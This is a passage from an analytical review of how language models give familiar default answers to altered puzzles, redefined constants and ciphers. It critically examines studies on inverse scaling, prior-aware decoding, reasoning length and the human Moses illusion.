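The effects of the two exchanges added up to 68% of the gap between firm statements and rumours in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, while exchanges along random directions had almost no effect. The paper's summary describes these figures as the share of authority's effect that the exchange reproduces, which overstates the result. If the direction carried the whole effect, each exchange would close the whole gap, and the total would be 200%. A single exchange therefore reproduced 15% to 34% of the effect on average, which is still good evidence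 that the networks use this signal without outside interference.

Other signals were easy to detect but had little influence. In questions about states and countries, a similar direction distinguished the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, yet changing it at any single layer shifted the answers by less than 4 percentage points. The directions also depended on the subject. For questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from colours closed only 9% of the gap, compared with 57% for one learned from the same kind of question.

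This experiment measures how much weight a network gives to the prompt, not the prior itself. Answering "green" is not a default error when the prompt mentions purple grass only as a rumour.

### The prior in Llama 3

Zhang and colleagues looked for the prior itself by giving Llama 3 three tasks that each had only one correct answer: counting identical letters, decoding a cipher with a shift of 1, and joining the first letters of a list of words. The model was best at counting when the answer was a multiple of ten, and it got most other lengths wrong every time.

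The model decoded "infidel" as "infield" because of the token it chose. The correct answer begins with the token "inf", but the model wrote "in", which is more common. It could still have completed "infidel" from there, but it wrote "field".

To find layers tied to the prior, the researchers compared two rankings of the possible first tokens. One ranked the model's guesses before it received the code, which was their measure of the prior. The other came from applying the logit lens to each layer on ordinary cipher questions. They made this comparison for 10,000 questions and used the same approach for the other tasks. In most layers, the two rankings had a significant positive correlation for either nearly all questions or almost none.

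Zhang and colleagues conclude that only certain layers encode the prior. But the result is a correlation, and the threshold for significance may be low. With several thousand tokens in a ranking, a correlation of just 0.05 would be significant. A layer that slightly but consistently favors common tokens could therefore show a significant correlation on every question without having much effect on the answers.

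The researchers then compared the instruction not to rely on prior knowledge with light fine-tuning, which adds a small number of trainable weights to the network and leaves the original ones unchanged. They tested the fine-tuned models only on answers that had not appeared in the fine-tuning examples. If a model was tested on a sequence of 43 letters, none of its fine-tuning examples had 43 as the answer, so it couldn't have simply learned to write 43 more often.

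| Version | Counting | Shift cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| Original model with the added instruction | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| All layers fine-tuned | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Best single layer fine-tuned | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

After fine-tuning, the model no longer did best at multiples of ten. It made more mistakes on longer sequences, as we would expect if the difficulty of counting now mattered more than how common the answer was. The best single layers to change were early ones, but this doesn't show that the prior is located there, because changing an early layer affects every layer after it.

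### Whether the correct answer was already there

Zhang and colleagues argue that the model already had the information it needed but answered incorrectly because of the prior. This is plainly true in the "infidel" example, since the model had just written out the right letters.

For counting and acronyms, the best evidence is that the added instruction raised accuracy to nearly 50%, so the model must have been able to solve many of the problems it had got wrong. But the instruction might have changed how the model worked, for instance by making it write out more steps, so this doesn't show that the model had also computed the right answer when it failed. The instruction hardly helped with the cipher, even though the cipher is the clearest example of the error.

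Fine-tuning is harder to interpret because it can teach a model something new as well as bring out what it could already do. The researchers trained the model on 2,000 to 8,000 examples, 50 times each, so it had plenty of opportunity to learn. As a control, they also fine-tuned it on multiplication and on writing a letter a given number of times. The correct answers are all rare strings, so the prior should matter little. Accuracy improved much less than on the main tasks, which suggests that fine-tuning helped with the main tasks partly by weakening the prior. However, multiplying three-digit numbers may also be harder to learn than joining first letters.

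The researchers trained a probe, a small additional network, to extract the answer from the model's internal numbers. It did well when the same answers appeared in training and testing, but its accuracy fell to 0% on new answers. A probe can fail even if the information is present, so this result doesn't settle whether the model contains the answer.

The team also tried a direction that Minder and colleagues had found earlier. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes it as a "knob" in one layer that controls how much a model relies on the prompt rather than prior knowledge. Turning it towards the prompt lowered Llama 3's accuracy from 11.5% to 9.5% on counting and from 12.8% to 3.9% on acronyms. The preference for common words may therefore work differently from the choice between a fact stated in the prompt and a remembered one, even though both produce default errors.

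A more direct test would track the scores of "inf" and "in" across the layers on questions the model gets wrong. If "inf" led in the middle layers and lost its lead later, the correct answer would have been present before the more likely word replaced it. To find the cause, researchers could then swap internal values between questions with common answers and questions with rare ones, as Shih and colleagues did with firm claims and rumours.

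### Prior-aware decoding

Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024), in *Mitigating the Problem of Strong Priors in LMs with Context Extrapolation*, propose a correction that changes only the output scores. They later renamed it prior-aware decoding, where "decoding" means choosing the next token. It has four steps:

1. Give the model the full prompt and record its scores, L_O.
2. Give it a weakened prompt, usually the same text without the instruction, and record its scores, L_W.
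3. Calculate L_O + α(L_O − L_W), where α sets the strength of the correction.
4. Choose the next token from the new scores, and repeat for each token.

Their example asks GPT-2 to continue "The alphabet except H: A-B-C-D-E-F-G-". The correct next letter is I. The weakened prompt contains only the letters.

| Scores | H | I | H minus I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, L_O | −74.8 | −77.8 | 3.0 |
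| Weakened prompt, L_W | −68.1 | −73.8 | 5.7 |
| Corrected with α = 4 | −101.6 | −93.8 | −7.8 |

For H, the corrected score is −74.8 + 4 × (−74.8 + 68.1) = −101.6. For I, it is −77.8 + 4 × (−77.8 + 73.8) = −93.8.

The last column gives the log-odds of H over I. Without the instruction they are 5.7, or about 300 to 1 in favour of H. The instruction lowers them by 2.7, to 3.0, which still leaves H about 20 times as probable as I. The correction multiplies the instruction's effect by 1 + α, so with an α of 4 the log-odds become 5.7 − 5 × 2.7 = −7.8, which makes I more than 2,000 times as probable as H. With an α of 1 they would be 0.3, and H would still be more probable.

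Douglas and colleagues derive the formula by treating the model's probabilities as a blend of two distributions. One follows the whole prompt, and the other follows only the familiar pattern in the nearby text:

p_model ∝ p_whole^γ × p_nearby^(1 − γ)

Solving for the first gives

p_whole ∝ p_model^(1 + α) × p_nearby^(−α), with α = (1 − γ) / γ

For example, if the whole prompt has one third of the weight, the right α is 2. In practice nobody knows γ, and it may vary between prompts.

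They tested the method on eleven models using four tasks. In two of them, the model had to repeat a text without obeying an instruction inside it, or end a repeating pattern with an unexpected symbol. The other two involved words with new meanings and familiar sequences with a change, such as a skipped letter. The table shows the average probability of a correct answer for four of the models, without the correction and with an α of 2.

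| Model | Instruction in the text | Unexpected ending | New meanings | Changed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 86.9% → 99.0% | 1.8% → 5.2% | 47.8% → 59.2% | 0.4% → 26.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.7% → 41.7% | 4.1% → 46.5% | 56.8% → 83.6% | 41.2% → 58.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.5% → 77.8% | 3.4% → 34.5% | 55.7% → 87.2% | 47.8% → 66.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 80.5% → 85.5% | 28.5% → 24.4% | 51.4% → 79.1% | 52.6% → 64.9% |

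The correction helped in 41 of the 44 combinations of model and task. The average gain across all 44, calculated from the individual scores, is about 15 percentage points. A later version of the paper gives 30, which those scores don't support. The models date from 2019 to 2023, so newer ones may need the correction less or respond to it differently.

Removing the instruction is an intervention, so L_O − L_W measures the instruction's causal effect on the scores. In the alphabet example, the instruction clearly pushed the output in the right direction, but not far enough. This doesn't show where in the network the usual answer outweighed the instruction, or that the network contains two separate processes like those in the formula. Any method that increased the instruction's effect might have helped.

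The correction requires running the model twice for every token and having access to its scores. A large α amplifies errors in the scores as well as the effect of the instruction. If the errors in the two sets of scores are independent and equally large, an α of 2 makes the typical error 3.6 times larger, and an α of 4 makes it 6.4 times larger. The researchers chose tasks in which familiar patterns mislead models, so their results don't show how often the correction would spoil an answer when the usual one is right.

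Choosing the weakened prompt is harder for an altered riddle. A program can easily remove an instruction from the start of an alphabet prompt, but in the surgeon riddle the deciding fact is part of the story. To delete only the words that make the surgeon the boy's father, a user would have to know beforehand that those words matter. Douglas and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to consider only the most recent text, which weakens the prompt without requiring that knowledge. With an α of 2, this method improved accuracy by less than 1 percentage point on average.

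## Whether larger models and longer reasoning remove the error

Larger language models usually predict text better and score higher on most tests. A public contest in 2022 and 2023, the Inverse Scaling Prize, looked for exceptions, called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants submitted 99 tasks, of which 11 won third prizes. Nobody won a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize.

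### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Three of the winning tasks test directly for default errors:

- Memo Trap asks for a familiar saying with a new ending. One prompt asks for a quote that ends in "heavy" and starts it with "Absence makes the heart grow". The usual answer is "fonder".
- Redefine gives a familiar symbol a new meaning. If the prompt redefines π as 462, the first digit of π is 4, but the usual answer is 3.
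- Resisting Correction asks for an exact copy of a sentence that contains a mistake. One sentence includes the misspelling "prios", and the usual answer is "priors".

The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. People found the tasks easy. Paid annotators checked at least 50 examples of each task and agreed with the intended answer every time.

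On Memo Trap, accuracy fell steadily with scale in most model families. GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. On Redefine, the largest model in every family did worse than the smallest. In Resisting Correction, small models usually copied the flawed sentences exactly, while larger ones more often corrected them. This decline was steeper in two families that developers had trained further to give responses people rated highly, although that training should make a model better at following instructions.

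McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt. But a larger model could also make better use of the prompt and still do worse, if its prior grew faster. Suppose that a small model has barely learned the saying about absence. Its prior log-odds for "fonder" are 0.2 in base 10, and the instruction subtracts 0.3, which makes "heavy" slightly more probable. In a medium-sized model that has learned the saying well, the prior is 3 and the instruction subtracts 1, leaving odds of 100 to 1 for "fonder". In a very large model, the prior is 3.5 and the instruction subtracts 4, leaving odds of about 3 to 1 for "heavy". With these invented numbers, accuracy falls and then recovers, even though each model uses the instruction better than the one before.

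### Curves that turn upward

In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023) ran the eleven prize tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest, with 540 billion weights, took about five times as much computation to train as any of the contest's original models. On six tasks, including Memo Trap and Resisting Correction, accuracy fell and then rose as the models got larger. Four tasks, including Redefine, still showed inverse scaling, and one improved throughout.

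The researchers also added a solved example to the prompt, with or without written reasoning. The table gives accuracy by model size, in billions of weights.

| Task | Prompt | 1 | 8 | 62 | 540 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | Original | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
| Memo Trap | With a solved example | 55.1% | 53.1% | 69.7% | 65.9% |
| Memo Trap | With an example and reasoning | 4.5% | 77.1% | 90.4% | 82.5% |
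| Redefine | Original | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| Redefine | With a solved example | 69.3% | 65.2% | 64.6% | 65.3% |
| Redefine | With an example and reasoning | 47.8% | 62.5% | 64.8% | 71.4% |
| Resisting Correction | Original | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% |
| Resisting Correction | With a solved example | 96.1% | 88.8% | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| Resisting Correction | With an example and reasoning | 0.8% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 98.4% |

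The largest model still scored below chance on Memo Trap with the original prompt, so the upturn doesn't mean it has solved the task. The upturn also depends on that one model's result. The smallest model did better, but only about as well as guessing. It may not have known the sayings well enough to default to their usual endings.

Wei and colleagues speculate that the curves take their shape because each task contains an easier distractor task, such as completing the saying as usual. On this account, small models can do neither task, so they guess; medium-sized models do the distractor task; and large models can ignore it. This fits Memo Trap but not Resisting Correction, where the smallest model scored well above chance. A small model may copy well because copying is easy and it has no strong expectation of correct spelling.

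A solved example helped the largest model on all three tasks, and reasoning helped it further on Memo Trap and Redefine. The scores with reasoning come from matching the model's written answer, so guessing would score less than 50% and the true gain may be larger than it appears. But an example with an unusual ending also shows the model what kind of answer to expect, and a user who hasn't noticed the trap can't provide one. Telling the largest model to think step by step without an example did not give the same benefit, and the model scored 0.3% on Memo Trap. On tasks where this instruction lowered the score, the models often wrote no reasoning at all, so many of these failures may not be default errors.

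### Getting worse during training

Models of different sizes differ in both capacity and what they have learned, so comparing them can't show which of the two causes a decline. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, instead tested each of eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion weights, at eight points in training between 4 billion and 300 billion tokens of text.

Accuracy on Memo Trap fell during training, and it fell faster in the larger models. A network's size doesn't change during training, so the decline must come from what it learned. This is good evidence that the prior strengthens with training, because a model that has read a saying more often should be more certain of its ending.

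The other two tasks gave less clear results. More training generally improved performance on Resisting Correction, and only the 12-billion-parameter model got worse. On Redefine, neither size nor training had a clear overall effect, though the two largest models seemed to decline. Michaelov and Bergen chose tasks already known for inverse scaling, so their results don't show how common such declines are.

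Similar errors occur in code. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) describes programs that swap the names of two built-in Python functions, such as `len`, which measures length, and `print`, which displays text. Large models preferred a continuation that would be correct if the names had not been swapped. Large models no longer always fail this way. Gemini 2.5 Pro later solved nearly all of the short programs with swapped symbols.

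Among the newer models that Fascendini and colleagues tested, those that recalled the riddles better also tended to answer the original versions more accurately (rank correlation 0.88). A more capable model may therefore have both a stronger prior toward the familiar answer and a better chance of overcoming it.

### Redefined constants

*Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea behind Redefine to 15 mathematical and physical constants and 16 units of measurement, and tested 19 models with thinking mode off. Some prompts gave a constant a new value that was close to the real one (π = 4.5), far from it (π = 500) or unrealistic (π = −10). Others replaced one constant with another, such as π with Planck's constant, a tiny number from quantum physics.

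The questions had three levels of difficulty. For π, the easiest asked for its first digit, the next for π multiplied by 3, and the hardest for the Earth's surface area. The researchers called an answer anchored if the model had been right before the redefinition and was wrong afterwards, for example by still giving 3 as the first digit.

The table shows the number of anchored answers out of 15 for two model families, with the most extreme redefinitions and no multiple-choice options.

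| Model | New value, easiest question | New value, hardest question | Swapped constant, easiest question | Swapped constant, hardest question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 3 405B | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Mistral Large (123B) | 5 | 8 | 10 | 11 |

The largest model in each family gave the most anchored answers to the hardest questions. Model size made almost no difference on the easiest question with a new value. There were only 15 constants, so a difference of one or two answers means little.

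The definition of an anchored answer may explain part of the trend. A model can give one only if it could answer the question with the real value, and larger models can answer more of the hard physics questions. The share of previously correct answers that became wrong would be a fairer measure.

The expected answers to some of the hardest questions are also doubtful. The surface area of a sphere is 4πr², so if π is redefined as −10, the Earth's surface area comes out negative. A model that gives the real area might be ignoring the redefinition, or it might be reasonably treating it as a change in notation that doesn't affect the Earth's size. The questions about first digits don't have this problem, and they provide much weaker evidence that larger models do worse.

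Stringli and colleagues also compared plain questions with prompts that included solved examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. The prompt affected how often models anchored, but no prompt eliminated anchoring. Larger models were more likely than smaller ones to give a wrong answer rather than decline.

### Longer reasoning in o1

Longer reasoning could make default errors disappear, make them rarer, or limit them to harder and less familiar cases. A single score can't distinguish these outcomes. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of o1 on some of the tasks they had used the year before and found signs of all three.

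On acronyms, the error seemed to disappear with o1, which was correct 100% of the time with first letters and 99.9% of the time with second letters, compared with 76% and 3% for GPT-4. However, o1 used far more tokens for the second letters, according to OpenAI's reported counts, though the reasoning itself was hidden. Apparently the rarer version, second letters, was still harder for o1, but the extra reasoning made up for the difficulty.

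o1 decoded ciphers much more accurately than GPT-4, but the gap between probable and improbable answers did not shrink. o1 decoded 92% of messages when the answer was a highly probable sentence and 47% when it was a highly improbable one, compared with 51% and 13% for GPT-4. The odds of a correct answer were about 13 times as high for the most probable sentences as for the least probable ones with o1, and about 7 times as high with GPT-4. o1 also used more tokens when the answer was improbable, both on ciphers and on the three other tasks that varied the probability of the answer.

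A task's rarity still affected o1's performance, but mainly in harder cases. o1 sorted ordinary lists of words about equally well in alphabetical and reverse order. When every word began with "i", so that the first letter no longer helped, it did substantially better in alphabetical order. Similarly, it decoded text shifted by 12 or 13 letters equally well when the answer was a probable sentence, but did better with the more familiar shift of 13 when the answer was improbable. A tester who used only the easier examples would have concluded that rarity no longer mattered.

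McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons why reasoning may not remove these effects. A model writes its reasoning one token at a time, so common text can have the same advantage there as in a direct answer. A model that compares several lines of reasoning might also choose one because it leads to a more common answer. They could not test either idea because they had no access to o1's reasoning.

### Reasoning about surprising findings

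Expectations can mislead even when nobody has altered the question. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested models on 40 published findings about the effects of policies and other events. In one well-known study, day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late. The paper classed each finding as obvious, ambiguous or counter-intuitive, according to what an informed layperson would expect. Four models answered each question ten times with each of five prompts.

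The main comparison used questions with three options: an increase, a decrease or no significant change. Asking the models to think step by step raised their accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on obvious findings but by only 13.8 points, from 70.0% to 83.8%, on counter-intuitive ones. In a statistical analysis of all the questions, the instruction multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 17 for obvious findings and about 5 for counter-intuitive ones.

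He interprets this as a strong intuitive prior that reasoning only partly overcomes. The starting scores don't fit this interpretation very well. A gain of 26.7 points requires a starting score of 73.3% or lower, so without step-by-step reasoning, the models did at most slightly better on obvious findings than on counter-intuitive ones. If their immediate answers came from intuition, they should have done much better on the obvious findings.

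The errors are better evidence of a default. When the correct answer was an increase, 72% of the wrong answers predicted a decrease rather than no change. Taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy on counter-intuitive findings only from 69% to 71.9%, which suggests the models repeated the same mistakes rather than making random ones.

A study's citation count did not predict how accurately the models answered the question about it (p = 0.84). The models answered the day-care question correctly only 39% of the time, although the study behind it is one of the most widely cited in behavioural economics. The paper reporting these results concludes that models have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it when it conflicts with intuition. That may be right, but citations are a rough measure of how often training text describes a finding, and 40 questions are too few to rule out a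 moderate effect.

The classification is also uncertain. Three people who checked it showed only limited agreement. Only eight of the three-option questions had counter-intuitive answers. Researchers still dispute one of the two hardest findings, that laws allowing people to carry concealed handguns increase violent crime.

Across all five prompts, GPT-5.2 answered 94.5% of the counter-intuitive three-option questions correctly, compared with 73.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 64.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43.2% for GPT-4.1. GPT-5.2 rarely made the error on these questions, but Claude Opus 4.6 made it more often than the smaller Sonnet.

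### Thinking mode on and off

Thinking mode differs from a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning in that developers train models to use it, and it can produce thousands of tokens of reasoning. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, compared several models with this mode on and off. They altered 84 mathematics problems, some from the AIME, an American competition for school students, and the rest from the MATH500 collection. They also used 80 trivial versions of ten famous puzzles. In one, the rabbits from the puzzle behind the Fibonacci sequence are "permanently infertile", so their number never grows.

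The table shows accuracy with thinking mode off and then on.

| Model | Trivial puzzles | Altered AIME problems | Altered MATH500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% → 37.2% | 43.4% → 29.6% | 47.1% → 30.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% → 38.0% | 42.7% → 20.8% | 53.5% → 23.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% → 52.8% | 50.7% → 46.7% | 36.0% → 32.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% → 65.6% | 52.2% → 46.1% | 49.8% → 48.0% |

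Every score was lower with thinking on, though the differences for Gemini, and for Claude on mathematics, are small enough to be due to chance. On the puzzles, the models usually recognized the altered conditions, according to another model that read the beginning of each response. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B was judged to have recognized them in 96% of its attempts but solved the puzzle in only 37%.

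Jang and colleagues describe three patterns in the reasoning. In some responses, models considered one interpretation after another until they abandoned the plain one. In others, they used only part of the instructions, and in still others they treated an unusual condition as a typing or translation error. In one response, the model decided that the infertile rabbits were only temporarily infertile, which restored the Fibonacci sequence. In another, the model assumed that the statement that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi was a typo, and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

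Suspected typos do not seem to explain all of the errors. Qwen3-32B was tested with three hints stating that the problem contained no typos and that it must follow the instructions as given. Its accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, so the hints seemed to help, but most of the errors remained.

More reasoning can make a default error worse because a model continues its own text. Once it has written a few steps of a familiar solution, the remaining steps become more probable. Jang and colleagues looked for this effect by measuring whether each paragraph of a model's reasoning was more similar to the solution of the original problem or to that of the altered one. Accuracy stayed about the same until roughly 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, and then fell sharply. When thinking models answered incorrectly, this share grew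 as the reasoning went on. This fits the explanation, but a model that went wrong for another reason might also drift towards the familiar solution.

The researchers then interrupted Qwen3-32B after a set number of tokens and made it answer.

| Limit on reasoning | Altered AIME problems | Original AIME problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 51.5% | 28.7% |
| 6,000 tokens | 39.7% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 tokens | 36.0% | 57.4% |
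| None | 29.6% | 72.8% |

This is the study's strongest evidence that long reasoning can cause default errors, because only the amount of reasoning changes. But the limit that helped most with the altered problems lowered the model's score on the originals by 44 points, so a short limit is not a general remedy. A user would need to know which kind of problem it was to choose the right limit.

The size of these effects may not be typical. Only 34 altered AIME problems passed the checks, and the 80 puzzles are variations on ten ideas. The puzzles also drew on earlier collections of easy problems that models get wrong. Results on the trivialised puzzles of Malek and colleagues were mixed. o1 and o3 did much better than GPT-4o, but the thinking version of Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than the ordinary version.

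The kind of reasoning can matter as well as the amount. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) examined small models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek R1's output. On arithmetic problems with counterfactual premises, they mostly worked straight through without checking their steps. Making them start with a word such as "Okay" led them to go back and check, and improved performance by up to 60%. These models did better with more reasoning of a particular kind, whereas Qwen3-32B did better on altered problems when the researchers cut its reasoning short.

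The models that Jang and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) includes newer ones and reports that thinking raised Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 6.3 points and that a higher reasoning setting raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's by 5.0. These were ordinary riddles from many cultures, which are solved by looking for a hidden meaning, so the gains don't show whether thinking helps when a riddle's trick has been removed. Search may not solve the problem either, because it can reinforce familiar associations. One Swahili riddle from Kenya asks for the home of the "Lunatic Express", a nickname for the Uganda Railway, and several models answered with the railway itself.

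## What a wrong answer on an altered problem shows

People who conclude from default errors that language models cannot reason usually rely on an argument like this:

1. The model solves the original problem.
2. The altered version takes no more skill than the original.
3. The model answers the altered version with the solution to the original.
4. Therefore the model recites solutions and does not reason.

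The argument's premises could all be true and its conclusion false. In early January, many people write the old year on forms even though they know what year it is. At best, recitation is the most likely explanation of the errors, so the argument's strength depends on how well other explanations fit.

It is easy to check whether a model solves the original, but each altered puzzle has to be compared with its own original. A model that scores 80% on a set of originals and 50% on the altered versions may have failed some puzzles in both forms, and the argument does not apply to those. If the model remembers the solution to an original, that supports the conclusion for that puzzle, but the drop in scores doesn't measure how much worse the model reasons about the altered version.

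### Setting aside a familiar answer

An altered puzzle often takes less calculation than the original. However, a solver who knows the original has to set its answer aside, so the altered version can be hard for them even when it is easy for a newcomer. Most of the Princeton adults who did well on altered riddles probably didn't know the originals.

Psychologists have also studied people who do know the familiar answer. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the story is about Noah. Erickson and Mattson described this Moses illusion in 1981. They warned participants that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer, and included four such questions. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) recount in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* that participants gave the usual answer 52.3% of the time despite having the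 relevant knowledge. The figure was 26.5% when the task was to judge statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" as true or false. The illusion disappeared when Nixon replaced Moses.

Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted, and always offered "can't say" as an option. The students chose the usual answer to 49% of the distorted questions and "can't say" to 39%. Missing knowledge may explain some of these errors, since other students could supply the correct name or term only 69.7% of the time when asked directly. But it probably can't explain all of them, because even if students chose the usual answer every time they lacked the knowledge, that would account for only about 30 of the 49 percentage points. In later experiments, offering money for correct answers reduced the errors only slightly.

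One explanation is partial matching, which Büttner (2002) reviews in *Moses and the Ark*, a doctoral thesis on such illusions. People stop comparing a question with what they remember once enough of it fits. This usually works, because everyday speech rarely matches a memory exactly. Moses fits in place of Noah because both are Old Testament patriarchs, but Nixon doesn't fit. People make the error even after reading the question aloud, so they haven't just skipped the name.

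*Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* reports, from two experiments, that a hard-to-read font makes people less likely to fall for the illusion. But the font also made them less likely to answer the undistorted question correctly, so distrusting the familiar answer can lead to mistakes when that answer is right.

These results cast doubt on the premise that an altered version takes no more skill to solve, at least for people who know the original. They also show that a person can have the necessary knowledge and still give the usual answer. But the Moses illusion differs from models' errors on altered puzzles in two ways. Someone who overlooks the name in the Moses question can still give the number the questioner seems to want, whereas the changed words in an altered puzzle determine the answer. Also, people who fall for the illusion generally don't notice the change, while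 models sometimes repeat the changed detail and still give the usual answer.

### The question the writer meant

A wrong answer to a question as written can be the right answer to the question the writer meant. If a reader asks a librarian for Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Five*, the librarian should fetch *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, even though Anthony Burgess wrote a novel called *1985*.

Psycholinguists call this noisy-channel interpretation. The term comes from information theory, where a channel carries a message and noise may change it on the way. A reader who receives the words r has to infer the intended message m:

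P(m | r) ∝ P(m) × P(r | m)

P(m) is the probability that someone would want to say m, and P(r | m) is the probability that a slip would turn m into r. Most readers of the sentence "The waiter handed the menu the customer" will assume that the customer received the menu, because leaving out "to" is a common slip and few people would want to say that a menu received a customer.

The earlier Bayes' rule example, with 999 originals and one altered version, explained why a model might give the usual answer. The same calculation is also a defence of the model, which may have correctly inferred that the user had misquoted a famous puzzle.

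The defence is plausible only for some edits. Someone copying the chameleon puzzle could easily type 15 instead of 13, but nobody would accidentally add that the surgeon is the boy's father or that the rabbits are permanently infertile. If models are correcting misprints, they should give the usual answer much more often when the edit looks like a slip. Researchers could test this by having people rate how likely each edit is to be an accident, without showing them the models' answers.

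A correct guess about the writer's intention also doesn't fully excuse the answer. The librarian would normally mention the title, and a model can likewise point out a possible misprint or answer both versions. In the transfusion case, silently treating the parents' consent as a misprint for refusal could lead to a serious mistake.

Stating that the wording is deliberate tests the defence more directly. In the earlier example, the changed word left odds of about 10 to 1 in favour of the original. If someone who altered the problem is 1,000 times as likely to add such a statement as someone who miscopied it, the odds become about 100 to 1 against the original, and the probability of the usual answer should fall from 91% to 1%. Hints of this kind had a much smaller effect on Qwen3-32B, which still made more than four fifths as many errors on the altered competition problems as it did without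 them. In the Resisting Correction task, larger models also often corrected a misspelling when told to copy the sentence exactly.

A statement about the wording may also help by prompting the model to read more carefully. A tester should therefore compare it with an equally long instruction to read carefully. If both help equally, the model probably overlooked the change rather than treating it as a mistake.

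Reder and Kusbit ran a similar test on people in 1991. Some participants had to take each question literally and answer "can't say" if it contained an error, while others had to ignore small errors and answer the question as intended. Büttner reports that participants were slower and less accurate on the literal task. They still missed the error in about a third of the distorted questions, according to figures that Speckmann and Unkelbach cite. If people noticed the wrong name and chose to overlook it, the literal task should have been no harder than the other, so they do not seem to be making a conscious choice to cooperate. They might still be correcting the question automatically, but that is a weak excuse when the instructions say to take every word literally.

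Another test is whether the model notices the change. If it doesn't, it misread the problem. If it notices the change, calls it a misprint and solves the original, the defence succeeds. This is partly true of the response about the ants that "randomly pick the clockwise direction". If the model accepts the change as intended and still gives the usual answer, the defence fails. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this when it confirmed that the boat could carry the whole load and then proposed five crossings.

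This test also has weaknesses. Asking a model what has changed may draw its attention to a detail it would otherwise have missed, so the tester should ask in a separate session or after the model has answered. The model's explanation may also not describe what produced its answer.

### The grape-juice story

Sometimes the model hasn't been asked a question. In August 2020, Marcus and Davis published *GPT-3, Bloviator*, a critique of OpenAI's new model GPT-3. In one of their prompts, someone pours a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks okay. The person tries sniffing it but has a bad cold, is very thirsty, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." At the time, GPT-3 had no post-training as an assistant and simply continued whatever text it received.

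Marcus and Davis comment that GPT-3 seems to treat grape juice as a poison, although cranberry and grape is a common mixture. In their view, the model wrote the line because similar words often follow sentences about being unable to smell something and drinking it. They argue that an intelligent agent would instead have worked out whether the mixture was safe.

Their explanation of the line is plausible, but it also gives us a reason to doubt that the line shows what GPT-3 had learned about grape juice. A writer would include a careless addition, a drink that looks normal and a failed attempt to smell it in a story about an accidental poisoning, but would have no reason to mention the cold in a story about an ordinary drink. GPT-3 had to continue the text, and a death fits the genre well. A novelist who knows that grape juice is harmless might write the same line.

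Marcus and Davis report that a different prompt produced the correct answer. It began with a statement that some actions had serious consequences and others were fine, then repeated the story and ended with a question about whether the mixture was dangerous or safe. GPT-3 chose safe. Marcus and Davis reply that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. This is a good argument against relying on GPT-3, but it doesn't support their stronger claim that the model has "no sense whatsoever" of how words relate to the world.

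One correct choice between two options is weak evidence for the other side too, since guessing would succeed half the time. A better test would put many harmless and poisonous liquids into both prompts. If GPT-3 classified grape juice as safe and bleach as dangerous when asked directly, but the drinker died in every story it wrote, the genre would explain the deaths. If it couldn't tell harmless liquids from poisonous ones in either format, Marcus and Davis would have a much stronger case.

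The way they chose their examples also limits what the failures show. Of the 157 examples on their full list, they counted 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They call these numbers "essentially meaningless" because they had first tried the prompts on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it handled reasonably.

Genre may also affect today's assistants, for instance when they look for a trick in an altered riddle. But it is a weaker excuse for a wrong answer than it was for GPT-3, because the user of an assistant has asked a question and expects an answer.

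### Lacking an ability and failing to use it

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge on a particular occasion. Fluent speakers lose track of long sentences when they are tired, without forgetting their grammar. Similarly, the same default error could occur because a model has no procedure for solving the altered problem, because it has one but doesn't apply it, or because it applies it but still gives the usual answer.

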